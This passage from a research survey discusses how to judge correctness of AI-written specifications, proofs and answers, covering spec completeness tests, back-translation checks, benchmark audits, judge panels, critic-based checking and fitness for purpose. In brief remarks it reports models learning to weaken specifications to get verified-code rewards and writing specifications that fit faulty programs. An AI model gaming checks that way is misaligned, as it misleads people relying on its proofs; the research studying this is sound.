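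Lahiri's proposal builds on such examples. Each test consists of an input *i* and a correct output *o*, and the specification first has to accept every such pair. The tester then alters the outputs, for instance by dropping an item or changing a number, and measures how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{altered pairs that the specification rejects}}{\text{all altered pairs}}$$

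One task is to find the elements that two arrays share. For 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4's specification required every item in the result to occur in both arrays, and no item in the result to be repeated. It accepts the right answer and rejects the altered answer 6, which is not in the second array. But it doesn't require the result to include *all* the shared elements, so it also accepts 4 alone or 5 alone, and would accept an empty list, as with sorting. Its completeness was 0.6.

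The researchers who compiled this set of problems had read that specification and labelled it strong. Lahiri applied the test to 64 specifications, and the scores mostly agreed with the human labels, but at least two others labelled strong were also too weak. One, for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so a program could satisfy it by returning an enormous number.

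Examples can also be wrong. Three specifications labelled strong failed on the supposedly correct outputs because someone had copied the outputs wrongly. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25. In these cases, a person had to look at both the specification and the test to find out that the error was in the test.

Such tests can support a statistical claim about the match. If a person judges 300 randomly drawn input-output pairs and the specification agrees every time, the rate of disagreement is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. But a long list paired with an empty output may never come up in a random sample, so the tester has to think of it.

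Testers can also alter programs instead of outputs. In a method by Endres and colleagues that Lahiri describes, a model writes faulty versions of a correct program, and a good specification should reject them. This requires a correct program to start from. Another system, AlphaVerus, looks for a trivial program that meets the specification, a search that would find the empty list. Amster and colleagues explain that without this step, a model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken its specifications.

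### Translating the specification back into English

Translating a specification back into English lets people who cannot read the formal language compare it with the request. In claimcheck, a tool by Amster and colleagues, one model translates the specification without being given the request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. They argue that showing a model the request and the specification together and asking whether they agree biases the answer, because a model given the request tends to read it into the specification.

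For example, one request is for a program that removes the first element of an array. The specification instead requires the output to equal the part of the array from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. For the array 5, 8, 9, the output should be 8, 9, but the specification requires 5, 8. The first model translated the specification as all elements except the last, and the second model reported that this did not match the request.

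Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal specification. The Dafny pairs come from short textbook programs, and the pairs in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq come from mathematics competition problems. Mismatched pairs were made by altering one side of a matching pair, for instance by negating the formal statement. A judge could do well on such a test just by noticing that someone had edited the specification, so 1,029 of the matching pairs contain a specification that was also edited, but without changing its meaning, for example with a double negation.

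| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 1,296 | 920 | 656 | 362 |
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Each score is the average of the percentage of matching pairs that the method accepts and the percentage of mismatched pairs that it rejects. A method that accepted every pair would score 50.

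Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the matching pairs. On Lean, claimcheck missed 11.6% of the mismatches, while the single model with the list missed 4.1%, so the simpler method was the better choice there for someone mainly worried about proving the wrong thing. The advantage also depends on which model is the judge. A stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91 and 95 when it was simply given both texts, and a version of the two-step method never beat the same model with the list by more than a point.

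On Dafny, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the matching pairs and rejected 94.5% of the mismatched ones. The share of accepted specifications that are wrong also depends on how many were wrong before the check. Amster and colleagues report that Bursuc and colleagues read the specifications in their own benchmark and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated from the task. If a quarter of a company's specifications were wrong and claimcheck had the same rates as on Dafny, about 2% of the specifications it accepted would be wrong.

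Real mismatches are probably harder to spot, though. Plain negations, the easiest kind to catch, make up 92% of the mismatches in the Isabelle pairs and 83% in the Rocq pairs, and every specification in the test is short enough to take in at once.

### Specifications written with the program in view

A model that writes a specification often receives the program as input, and the program may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this with 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the problem in English and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

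If a program is wrong, a specification that matches the problem should make the proof fail. But a proof can also fail because the specification is wrong or too hard for the verifier, so Wang and colleagues ran each specification on up to 40 test cases to see what it allowed. By this measure, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that matched the problem, and the share was almost the same for all three models.

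The verifier also accepted some wrong programs. Wang and colleagues call a specification *weak* if it requires too little to expose the mistake, and *misled* if it describes what the faulty program does instead of what the problem requires. Misled specifications were more common than weak ones for every model, and made up 27 of the 33 cases for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Right programs accepted (of 500) | Wrong programs accepted (of 903) | Wrong programs as a share of those accepted |
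|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 21% |

The figures in the last column would be lower for a collection with fewer wrong programs, but with this one, a user of GPT-5.4-mini's specifications would have learned very little from a successful proof. De Millo and colleagues guard against this by requiring the program and the specification to be independent.

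The problem can be hard to notice because a copied specification is easier to prove. In one contest problem, a shape grows from a single cell by repeatedly adding all the neighbouring cells, and the task is to compute how many cells the *n*th shape has. The first three shapes have 1, 5 and 13 cells. A correct program computes 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 specified that the result must equal 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved this immediately. Given the problem as well, it defined the count step by step, as the problem does, and the verifier could not complete the proof. The first proof shows only that the program computes its own formula, not that the formula gives the right number of cells, which is harder to prove and is what a user would care about.

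Wang and colleagues also had the models write down what the problem required before they saw the program, then revise the specification in response to the verifier's messages. The share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. A failed proof doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong, and a model that assumes the specification is wrong may edit a good one until it fits a bad program.

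These figures probably understate what current models can do. The models ran without extended reasoning, and the researchers could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, often because they were complex. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

### Valid specifications and correct ones

A grammatically correct specification can still describe the wrong system. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested models for both kinds of error in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several processes or computers act at once. Models wrote a specification for each of 100 systems from an English description. A parser checked the specification's grammar. Then a program called a model checker went through every state the specified system could reach and tested the properties listed in a separate file.

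| Model | Correct | Valid TLA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 89% |

All three models date from 2025. Part of the gap between the columns comes from naming. In 64% of the failures, the specification was well formed but its names did not match those in the file. For example, one specification of a clock called its main formula "Spec" where the file used "HC". With the correct names supplied, Claude Opus 4.5 rose to 26% and the average of the three models rose from 10% to 18.7%.

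Other choices lower the figure. Of the 30 specifications that passed without the names, nine described a system that never leaves its starting state. For another nine, the checker tested only whether variables held the right type of value. Without these 18, the average falls to 4%. A stricter test of whether the listed property has any effect lowers it to 1.7%, although that test counted 12 passes as failures because it could not handle their properties. The model checker's result was exact in every case, but the measured share of correct specifications varied elevenfold depending on what the researchers had it check.

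More recent models do better when they have a running system to compare with. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* describes a test in which models write specifications of 11 existing systems from their source code. The leading models scored close to 100% on grammar but averaged only about 46% on agreement with the systems' recorded behaviour. When asked to specify Etcd, a widely used database, Claude reproduced the specification in the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying method. In a specification of another system, ZooKeeper, a server kept a peer's old vote alongside the new one, whereas the real server replaces the old vote. Specula, an AI agent built for this task, now gets full marks on all 11 systems.

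That result shows that an agent can describe what a system does. It doesn't show whether the system does what people wanted, because a faithful description of a faulty system would also receive a perfect score. Such a description would be a misled specification in Wang and colleagues' terms.

### Cheap proofs of short statements

Until recently, writing proofs was the most laborious part of verification. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change this by writing the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project that supports the prediction. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic's researchers had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the writer Tom Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of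 Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover every input under 64 megabytes, whereas testing covers only a sample. The proofs concern the compiled code, so they don't assume that the compiler is correct, but they do rely on a model of the processor and the operating system. Claude also found bugs during the work that had gone unnoticed for years.

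"Does not crash" is a valuable requirement because attackers often exploit memory errors. It is also very short, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Essentially the same requirement was used for every library, and the test programs already existed. But it barely constrains the output, so a sorting library that always returned an empty list would meet it.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has the same advantage on a larger scale. The proof took 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), but the theorem's statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on it for centuries.

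Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, think the specification is now the scarce part of verification. In *The proof is in the spec*, they discuss a recent case in which an engineer had Claude formalize some code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to determine whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but isn't much reassured when a system is called "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things.

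The evidence mostly supports them, but proof is still a constraint for people who use a model once and leave the rest to a standard verifier. In Wang and colleagues' study, which gave the verifier 30 seconds per attempt, even GPT-5.5 got only a quarter of the correct programs verified. For a project that can run an agent for days, the two Anthropic results suggest that proof is seldom the obstacle when the statement is short and agreed on. Specifying everything that 123 libraries should do would be a different kind of work, because each library would need its own specification. For a library that reads documents, someone would have to define what every document means.

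### How much can people specify?

*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the software verification company Galois, argues that most systems cannot be formally specified. It distinguishes difficult tasks from merely expensive ones. Verifying all of GCC, a large and widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it because they broadly agree on what a compiler should do. The same is true of cryptographic libraries and operating system cores. But nobody could start verifying a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what a browser is.

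Even the PDF document format, which has a published standard and many programs that read it, has proved hard to specify formally. Users blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files, each a little differently. In a large collection of real files, most were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification that matched neither what existing readers do nor any agreed view of what they should do.

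The essay reports similar trouble with clients. When asked for a specification, one client might produce two slides and another 7,000 pages. If the system doesn't match the document, the client may reply that it doesn't matter or that the design changed six months ago. Clients often say they have never thought about whether some unusual behaviour should be allowed. On this account, a better interviewer couldn't extract the missing specification, because the client hasn't decided what it should be and may have no reason to. The essay says that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," so making proofs easier to produce doesn't help.

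*Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 meeting of researchers at the German conference centre Dagstuhl, is more hopeful. It predicts that programmers will increasingly generate code from high-level specifications, and that this will make writing and maintaining specifications an essential skill. But the participants disagreed about what a specification is. Some meant a document that describes how a program should behave, while others counted almost anything, including the code itself. They settled on discussing properties a specification can have, such as being formal or readable.

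Their best argument against Galois is that a partial specification is often available and worth having. Ekaterina Komendantskaya's talk concerned neural networks that control physical systems. Nobody can fully specify what such a network should do with every sensor reading, but engineers may know the distance at which a car must brake, or the dose above which a drug is dangerous, and requirements like these can be stated formally.

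The same report contains evidence for Galois's view. Mauricio Castillo-Effen, of Lockheed, questioned whether formalizing a requirement is translation, since the requirement may not contain the information that the formal version needs. He gave people and AI agents the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents, which he called "specifictions", but they committed to details too early and let the meanings of terms change. The people kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalized it. The report gives no figures for this comparison, and agents have improved since then, but his objection about missing information doesn't depend on how good the agent is.

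Another group at the seminar thought that people without expertise in a field shouldn't use a language model to help describe it formally, because they can't judge what the model produces. The group recommended the practice for experts, since a model can suggest unusual cases they have overlooked, such as a list that is empty or has two equal items. Someone still has to decide what should happen in those cases.

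The two sides disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Galois accepts that the core functions of most systems obey some specification, and recommends tools that make partial specifications, such as test cases, easier to write and immediately useful. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, also from Galois, argues that if AI automates proof, people could prove that whole classes of security flaws are absent instead of racing to repair them one by one. This is consistent with the essay, because the absence of memory errors is one property of a browser that people can state precisely.

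Galois's argument about complete specifications of systems like PDF readers is persuasive, but it doesn't follow that proofs about such systems are worthless. Neither the essay nor the seminar report estimates how much of people's work has even a partial specification. The difficulty of the work seems a poor guide to whether it has one. A compiler is much harder to write than a wedding speech, but its users agree far more closely on what it should do.

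## Defining correctness when the task has no specification

An *unspecified task* is one set without a complete rule for telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Much of what people ask chatbots to do is of this kind. For example, an official may want a one-page summary, for a minister, of a long report on hospital waiting times. A freelance designer may want to know whether a contract is fair if the client can cancel it with a week's notice but the designer has to give three months. Someone else may want a letter of condolence for a colleague whose husband has died.

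People still call some answers to these requests wrong. A summary is wrong if it says that waiting times fell when the report says they rose, and so is a letter that gives the husband the wrong name. Defining what makes a whole answer correct is harder. Researchers and engineers use at least five definitions, and how well each works depends on why the specification is missing.

### Why a specification can be missing

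In the previous section, *A*(*x*) was the set of answers that the person making a request *x* would accept. This set may be definite even if nobody has written down the rule for it. The minister's staff may send back every summary that doesn't open with the decision the minister has to make, without having had to explain why. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, an essay on AI and software engineering, call this tacit knowledge. They report that even at NASA, engineers pass on important knowledge informally, and that a failure to tell the operators at Chernobyl important details of the reactor's design contributed to the disaster.

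The set of acceptable answers may also be very large. Thousands of different letters would comfort the colleague about equally well. A task with many acceptable answers can still have an exact specification. "Name a prime number above 100" has infinitely many right answers, and a program can check any of them. Having many acceptable answers is a problem mainly for methods that compare each answer with a single prepared one.

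In other cases the set doesn't exist yet, because the requester hasn't decided. The official may not know whether the minister needs the summary to make a decision or to answer questions in parliament, and may only find out by reading a draft, which then helps determine the standard for judging it. Kang and Shaw describe a similar practice, exploratory programming, in which people write software partly to learn what it should do.

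Finally, competent people may disagree. One lawyer thinks the designer's contract is unfair because the notice periods differ, while another thinks it is fair because the designer knew the terms and the fee is high. Kang and Shaw mention the extreme case, which Rittel and Webber called "wicked" problems. In these, the people affected have competing interests and struggle to agree even on what the problem is, so there is no criterion for success.

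A single request can involve all of these difficulties, but they need different remedies. The minister's staff can write down their rule, and the official can make a decision. Neither remedy works for the two lawyers, who may still disagree after fully explaining their views.

### Matching a reference answer

The simplest oracle accepts an answer if it is equivalent to a *reference answer* prepared beforehand. Theoretical physics suits this method well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check and hard to guess.

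Some of the answers were formulas, which people can write in many equivalent ways. To avoid the errors that a language model would add when judging whether two formulas matched, the researchers turned the formulas into numbers. For example, one question was how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. The researchers added values for the particle's speed and mass and the material's properties, and asked for two numbers.

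The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems, but its score was initially lower because some of the reference answers were wrong. The researchers consulted the specialists about several problems where Astra's answer differed from the reference, and they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. The oracle had therefore rejected right answers, even though experts had prepared it and the questions had been chosen because their answers could be checked.

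In two other problems, the wording left a convention open, so more than one number was defensible. The researchers noticed this after the final runs and added the conventions the agents had used to the key. That was reasonable, but an agent that makes a different legitimate choice might still be marked wrong. The one problem that no agent solved asks for an equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge the solution involves some play on the terms in the question, so it is debatable whether Astra's only failure was a mistake in physics.

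If the 50 problems were a random sample from a larger set, the 95% interval for Astra's accuracy on that set would run from about 89% to nearly 100%. But the organizers invited specialists they knew, so it is unclear which larger set the problems represent. Grading by matching the final answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *PHYRD* (2026), another collection of physics problems, points out that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that an analytical argument is valid.

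Reference answers work much less well for the three everyday tasks. Graders can use them to check the figures in the minister's summary, but the best letter of condolence may not share a single sentence with the reference. For the contract, a reference verdict of "unfair" makes marking easy, but it reflects one lawyer's view, and a model would score 100% by always agreeing with whoever wrote the key.

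### Passing tests or a rubric

Very different answers can pass the same tests or satisfy the same *rubric*, a list of criteria that may carry different weights. The tests or criteria act as a partial specification, and they can be too strong or too weak in the same ways as a full one.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. Its answer is correct if it passes hidden tests, which come from the change that the project adopted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

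| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests use a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description doesn't mention |
| The tests check something that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The project's change fixed three faults at once, and the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

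These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole set. The audit doesn't show how many of the 362 unaudited problems have faults. Tests that are too weak are more likely to be among those 362, because models pass such tests easily and the auditors looked only at problems that models often failed.

When tests require a choice that the task description doesn't state, a model can pass if it has learned what the original programmers did. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it, which suggests that the model had learned this in training.

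OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some of the tests reject good solutions, and others check so little that incomplete ones pass. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, at least a tenth of the set must be broken tasks that those models passed.

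A rubric for the minister's summary might require that it fit on one page, open with the decision and contain no figure that isn't in the report. This records the staff's unwritten rules well, but a summary could meet every criterion and still leave out the most important finding. A letter of condolence might likewise satisfy a rubric by naming the husband and expressing sympathy, yet still read like a form letter. A designers' union and the client's lawyer would write different rubrics for the contract, so they would disagree about the criteria instead of the verdict.

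### Acceptance by competent judges

Another definition counts an answer as correct if competent people would accept it. The company Cognition designed its programming test FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would merge a change into the project's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the evaluator METR in which models with high scores on older tests often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept.

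The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, turning their judgment into criteria that software can apply, instead of reviewing each answer themselves. Some criteria are *blockers*, and an answer that fails any of them scores zero. Ordinary tests check whether the change works. Another check runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model judges qualities such as readability. FrontierCode is therefore partly a rubric that stands in for a judge, although it is much more careful than the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

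Maintainers can require more than correct behaviour. One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that every warning in the program should use. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error. Users see the same text either way, but the answer fails a blocker because it assumes that the function also writes to standard error, and a later change to the function could make that false. The maintainers also care about how safely people can change the code later, so a proof about what the program prints today could not distinguish the accepted version from the rejected one.

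Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more weight on "thoroughness", which covers requirements that the request doesn't state but that a programmer should infer. For example, if the request reports a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, the programmer should fix both. These requirements differ from the unstated ones that SWE-bench Verified was faulted for testing, because a competent person could infer them from the request and the code. Someone can find the second copy of a bug by looking for it, but few people would guess that a new function has to be called `get_annotation`. When the new version came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%.

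Real merge decisions are an imperfect standard too. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and the company says its reviews often found subtle problems in the merged versions. In one case, an AI agent found a security flaw in the merged code.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2024, three experts reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty ones, but later reviewers found faults in 82 of those that remained. For SWE-Bench Pro, engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200. The engineers were more than twice as likely to blame tests that check too little. Either group may have been more accurate, since there is no agreed set of correct judgments to check them against.

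Models are cheaper judges than people, but they make their own errors, and collecting more answers doesn't correct them. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, cite earlier work showing that such judges can be biased by an answer's length and by its position among the answers they compare. FrontierCode also uses a model to adapt the tests when an answer uses different names. This prevents the problem with `get_annotation`, but it makes the model part of the oracle. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of wrongly accepted answers is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but this doesn't show how many wrong answers FrontierCode still accepts.

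Adding judges helps when they make individual mistakes, but not when they have different standards. Suppose that 60% of contract lawyers consider the designer's contract fair. The majorities on two random panels of five will then contradict each other 43% of the time. A much larger panel would reliably show what most lawyers think, but not that the other 40% are mistaken. Reporting the 60% would be more informative than reporting the verdict.

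Choosing the judge can be difficult even when nobody disagrees. The best judge of the letter of condolence is the bereaved colleague, who can't judge it until someone has sent it. The official is the obvious judge of the summary, but if they are still deciding what the summary is for, they may reject a draft one day and accept the same draft the next.

### Surviving criticism

Marro and colleagues propose a definition for questions whose answers people can no longer check in full. Few people could confirm that a 50-page proof is valid, but many more could check a claim that one particular step is wrong. In their method, other models act as critics. A critic that objects to an answer has to supply a *witness*, such as a counterexample or a failing test, which someone can check by looking at a small part of the answer. A verifier *V* then examines the witness *w* within a budget *B* of time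 or effort. For a question *q* and an answer *a*, there are three possible results:

$$\mathrm{Check}_V(w;\,q,a,B)\in\{\text{upheld},\ \text{rejected},\ \text{unresolved}\}.$$

An answer is *critique-resilient* against a set of critics *C* if they produce no upheld critique showing either an error in the answer or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check within the budget. A correct answer can therefore fail if its explanation is too obscure.

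This kind of correctness depends on *C*, *V* and *B*. An answer that passes now may fail against a stronger critic or when the verifier has more time. A verdict against an answer is more lasting, because the definition requires a verifier that never upholds an invalid witness. An upheld counterexample therefore proves the answer wrong, whichever critic found it. In practice the verifiers are models and people, who may not meet this requirement.

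An answer is proven correct if it survives every possible objection from the critics. For example, trial division proves that 17 is prime by testing every possible objection, which here means every candidate divisor. Nobody can list every possible objection to a long proof or a summary, so its survival shows only that these critics found no objection that the verifier upheld.

Surviving the critics is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the critics expose a larger share of the wrong answers. Suppose that half of a model's answers are wrong and the verifier makes no mistakes. If the critics expose 90% of the wrong answers and no right answer fails for being obscure, about 9% of the surviving answers are wrong. If the critics expose only 10%, about 47% of the surviving answers are wrong.

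Marro and colleagues tested the method on mathematics with eight models, which wrote 352 questions and answered each other's. Models also judged the critiques, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' results on three mathematics competitions.

They then compared pairs of answers to the same question, using only answers that nobody had proved wrong. GPT-5.4 classified 160 of the 3,779 pairs (4.2%) as contradictory. If these classifications were right, each of those pairs included at least one wrong answer. The share was between 14% and 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the strongest models. This method can miss errors, because two wrong answers can agree.

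The models seem to have been better at finding errors than at avoiding them. With GPT-5.4 again as the standard, their critiques were right between 88% and 96% of the time, while their answers were right between 16% and 99% of the time. This supports the idea behind the method, at least in mathematics, but the standard was also a model's judgment.

The method's main limitation for unspecified tasks is that it drops a question if a critic shows that it is ambiguous in a way that changes the answer. For example, it would drop "Is this contract fair?" if a critic presented two views of fairness that lead to opposite verdicts. That makes sense for comparing models, but it removes many of the questions for which people need a definition of correctness. Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method suits ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis.

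The idea still applies to parts of an answer. A critic can quote a sentence from the summary and the page of the report that contradicts it. A critic can also show that the summary omits a finding, but the verifier then has to judge whether the finding was important enough to include. A critic may be right that a letter is too cold, but can't point to a witness for this in the letter, as they could for a wrong name.

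### Fitness for purpose

Kang and Shaw argue that "fitness for intended purpose" is a better goal for software than formal correctness. They reserve proof for critical systems where it is the best way to show fitness. For other systems, they accept less formal evidence that the software is good enough. The amount of evidence needed depends on how serious a failure would be and how closely people supervise the system.

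Suppose one in 20 of the letters a model drafts contains something hurtful. If senders read every draft and fix nine out of ten of the hurtful ones, one letter in 200 hurts its recipient. If a program sends the drafts unread, one in 20 does. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, but it may be acceptable only when someone checks the letters before they are sent.

A system can also meet its specification and be unfit for its purpose. Kang and Shaw describe the Lufthansa aircraft that overran a runway in 1993, killing two people. The software's condition for activating reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, relied on the assumption that the wheels would turn above a certain speed once the aircraft was on the ground. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway, so that assumption was false.

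This definition suggests a direct test for the minister's summary. Researchers could give some officials the full report and others only the summary, then compare their decisions. If both groups decide the same way, the summary has served that purpose, even if it looks nothing like a reference answer. For the contract, naming the purpose can replace a disputed question with a clearer one. A designer deciding whether to sign may mainly need to know whether a court would enforce the notice clause, and lawyers may agree about that even if they disagree about fairness.

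However, the definition needs someone to choose the purpose and say how good is good enough. It doesn't help the official who hasn't decided what the summary is for, or settle whose purpose counts when the designer and the client want different things from the contract. Kang and Shaw also argue that software that affects society must do more than serve its intended purpose, because the purpose itself may be unacceptable. A model could reproduce past decisions exactly as intended and still be unacceptable because those decisions were discriminatory.

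### Which claims each definition permits

Each of the five definitions permits some claims that people can establish with certainty and others that they can only estimate from a sample.

| "Correct" means that the answer | Possible absolute claim | Possible statistical claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | This answer is equivalent to the reference | How often the model will match references on new questions from the same source |
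| Passes tests or a rubric | This answer passes, or, with a proof, every answer the model can give will pass | How often the model will pass on new tasks with tests made in the same way |
| Is acceptable to competent judges | These judges accepted this answer | What share of similar judges would accept the model's answers to similar requests |
| Survives criticism | This answer is wrong, because a counterexample refutes it | How often the model's answers will survive the same critics, verifier and budget |
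| Is fit for its purpose | The answer meets an exact condition that the purpose requires, such as a length limit | How often users will achieve their purpose under similar conditions |

A proof that covers every answer requires a standard that a program can apply exactly, such as a word limit, so these proofs are possible only where automated tests are too. To prove that a minister's staff would accept every summary, someone would first have to replace the staff with an exact model of their judgments, and the proof would then be about that model.

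The statistical claims about judges need two samples, one of requests and one of people. Ten thousand letters judged by a single person give a precise estimate of that person's taste but almost no information about how much other people's tastes differ.

All these claims need a standard that stays the same during the test. The undecided official doesn't have one yet, so nobody can estimate how often a model will meet it. One can still make claims about requirements that hold whatever the official decides, such as that every figure in the summary must appear in the report. One can also measure the outcome of the whole exchange, such as how often officials get a summary they want to use within three drafts.

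### Can a trained model be correct at all?

Angius and Plebe (2023), in *From Coding To Curing*, reject the question that all these definitions try to answer. They argue that deep-learning models, a class that includes language models, can't be evaluated for correctness. People can evaluate only what they call "experimental computational validity", which is roughly whether the model behaves as wanted in experiments. Their title refers to a shift from writing programs to "curing" the data on which a model trains. With the first premise added to make the reasoning explicit, and the second stated in simplified form, the argument is as follows:

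1. A system can be correct or incorrect only if it implements a specification.
2. To implement a specification, a system must have been designed with the intention that it perform the specified function.
3. What a deep-learning model does depends much more on the selection and preparation of its training data than on its algorithms, and those algorithms don't comply with a requested specification.
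4. Therefore, a deep-learning model doesn't implement a specification.
5. Therefore, it can't be correct or incorrect, and experiments can establish only its validity.

The third premise describes language models fairly well. Nobody specified what a chatbot should do with a request for a letter of condolence and then wrote code to do it. The first premise is the weak one, because a system can satisfy a specification no matter how the system was made. If someone had typed the division program from the earlier section by accident, the proof that it works would still be valid. Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on how often their small trained models find the largest of four numbers, and those proofs don't depend on what anyone intended.

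Angius and Plebe could reply that these models satisfy a specification without implementing it, and that "correct" should apply only to implementations. That usage would be consistent, but it wouldn't rule out any claim in the table. Their argument is more persuasive about evidence. Training doesn't provide the kind of explanation that a programmer can turn into a proof, so most of the evidence about large models comes from experiments.

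One might also reply that the user supplies the missing specification. When someone asks whether 17 is prime, the request and the rules of arithmetic determine the right answer, regardless of how the model was trained. Angius and Plebe could object that the request comes after training, so nobody can have designed the model to meet it. But a compiler also receives programs written after it was built. Its designers followed a general rule that covers new programs, and developers similarly train chatbots to follow whatever instructions users give.

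The comparison with compilers also shows the limits of this reply. A compiler's general rule determines what it should do with every valid program, but "do what the user asks" determines only as much as the request does. Still, people now have language models write Lean proofs and solve physics problems, where stating what counts as a solution is much easier than finding one. As a claim about current use, then, Kang and Shaw go too far when they argue that people wouldn't need a generative model if they could specify precisely what it should reproduce from its data.

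How well the reply works for unspecified tasks depends on why the specification is missing. If the rule exists but is unwritten, the request can refer to it, and a model that has seen earlier summaries for the same minister may be able to infer it. If many answers are acceptable, the request can still rule out unacceptable ones. If the official hasn't decided what they want, they supply only part of a specification, and a model can't be faulted for missing what the official adds after seeing the draft.

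A designer who asks whether a contract is fair hasn't specified what "fair" means, and competent lawyers define it differently. If a model answers only "unfair", its answer depends on one of these definitions without stating which. The model could instead answer that the contract is unfair if fairness requires equal notice periods, and fair if it requires only that both sides understood the terms and agreed to them freely. Lawyers who disagree about fairness could then check each part of the answer against the contract and the facts of the negotiation.

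## Counterfactual and causal claims about correctness

People who disagree about the right answer to a question may still agree on how the answers to two questions should compare. For instance, two recruiters may want to interview different applicants for a job, but both insist that an applicant's first name shouldn't affect their chances.

Suppose a company has a language model rank its job applicants and interviews those at the top. People can ask how often the model is right, as judged by experienced recruiters or by how well the new employees perform. They can also ask whether an applicant's rank would change if only the name on the application changed, and what causes the model to rank applicants as it does.

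It takes different evidence to show whether a model ranks job candidates well, whether a candidate's name affects the ranking, and why. A model that agrees with recruiters 90% of the time may still rank Lakesha below an equally qualified Connor, while one that ignores names may rank people badly for other reasons. Finding that the name matters doesn't explain why, since the model may infer race from the name or may react to almost any change in the text.

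### Requirements on pairs of answers

A *relational property* is a requirement on how the answers to two or more related prompts compare. Write *f*(*x*) for the answer to prompt *x*, *T* for a change to the prompt, such as replacing one name with another, and *R* for the required relation. The property is then

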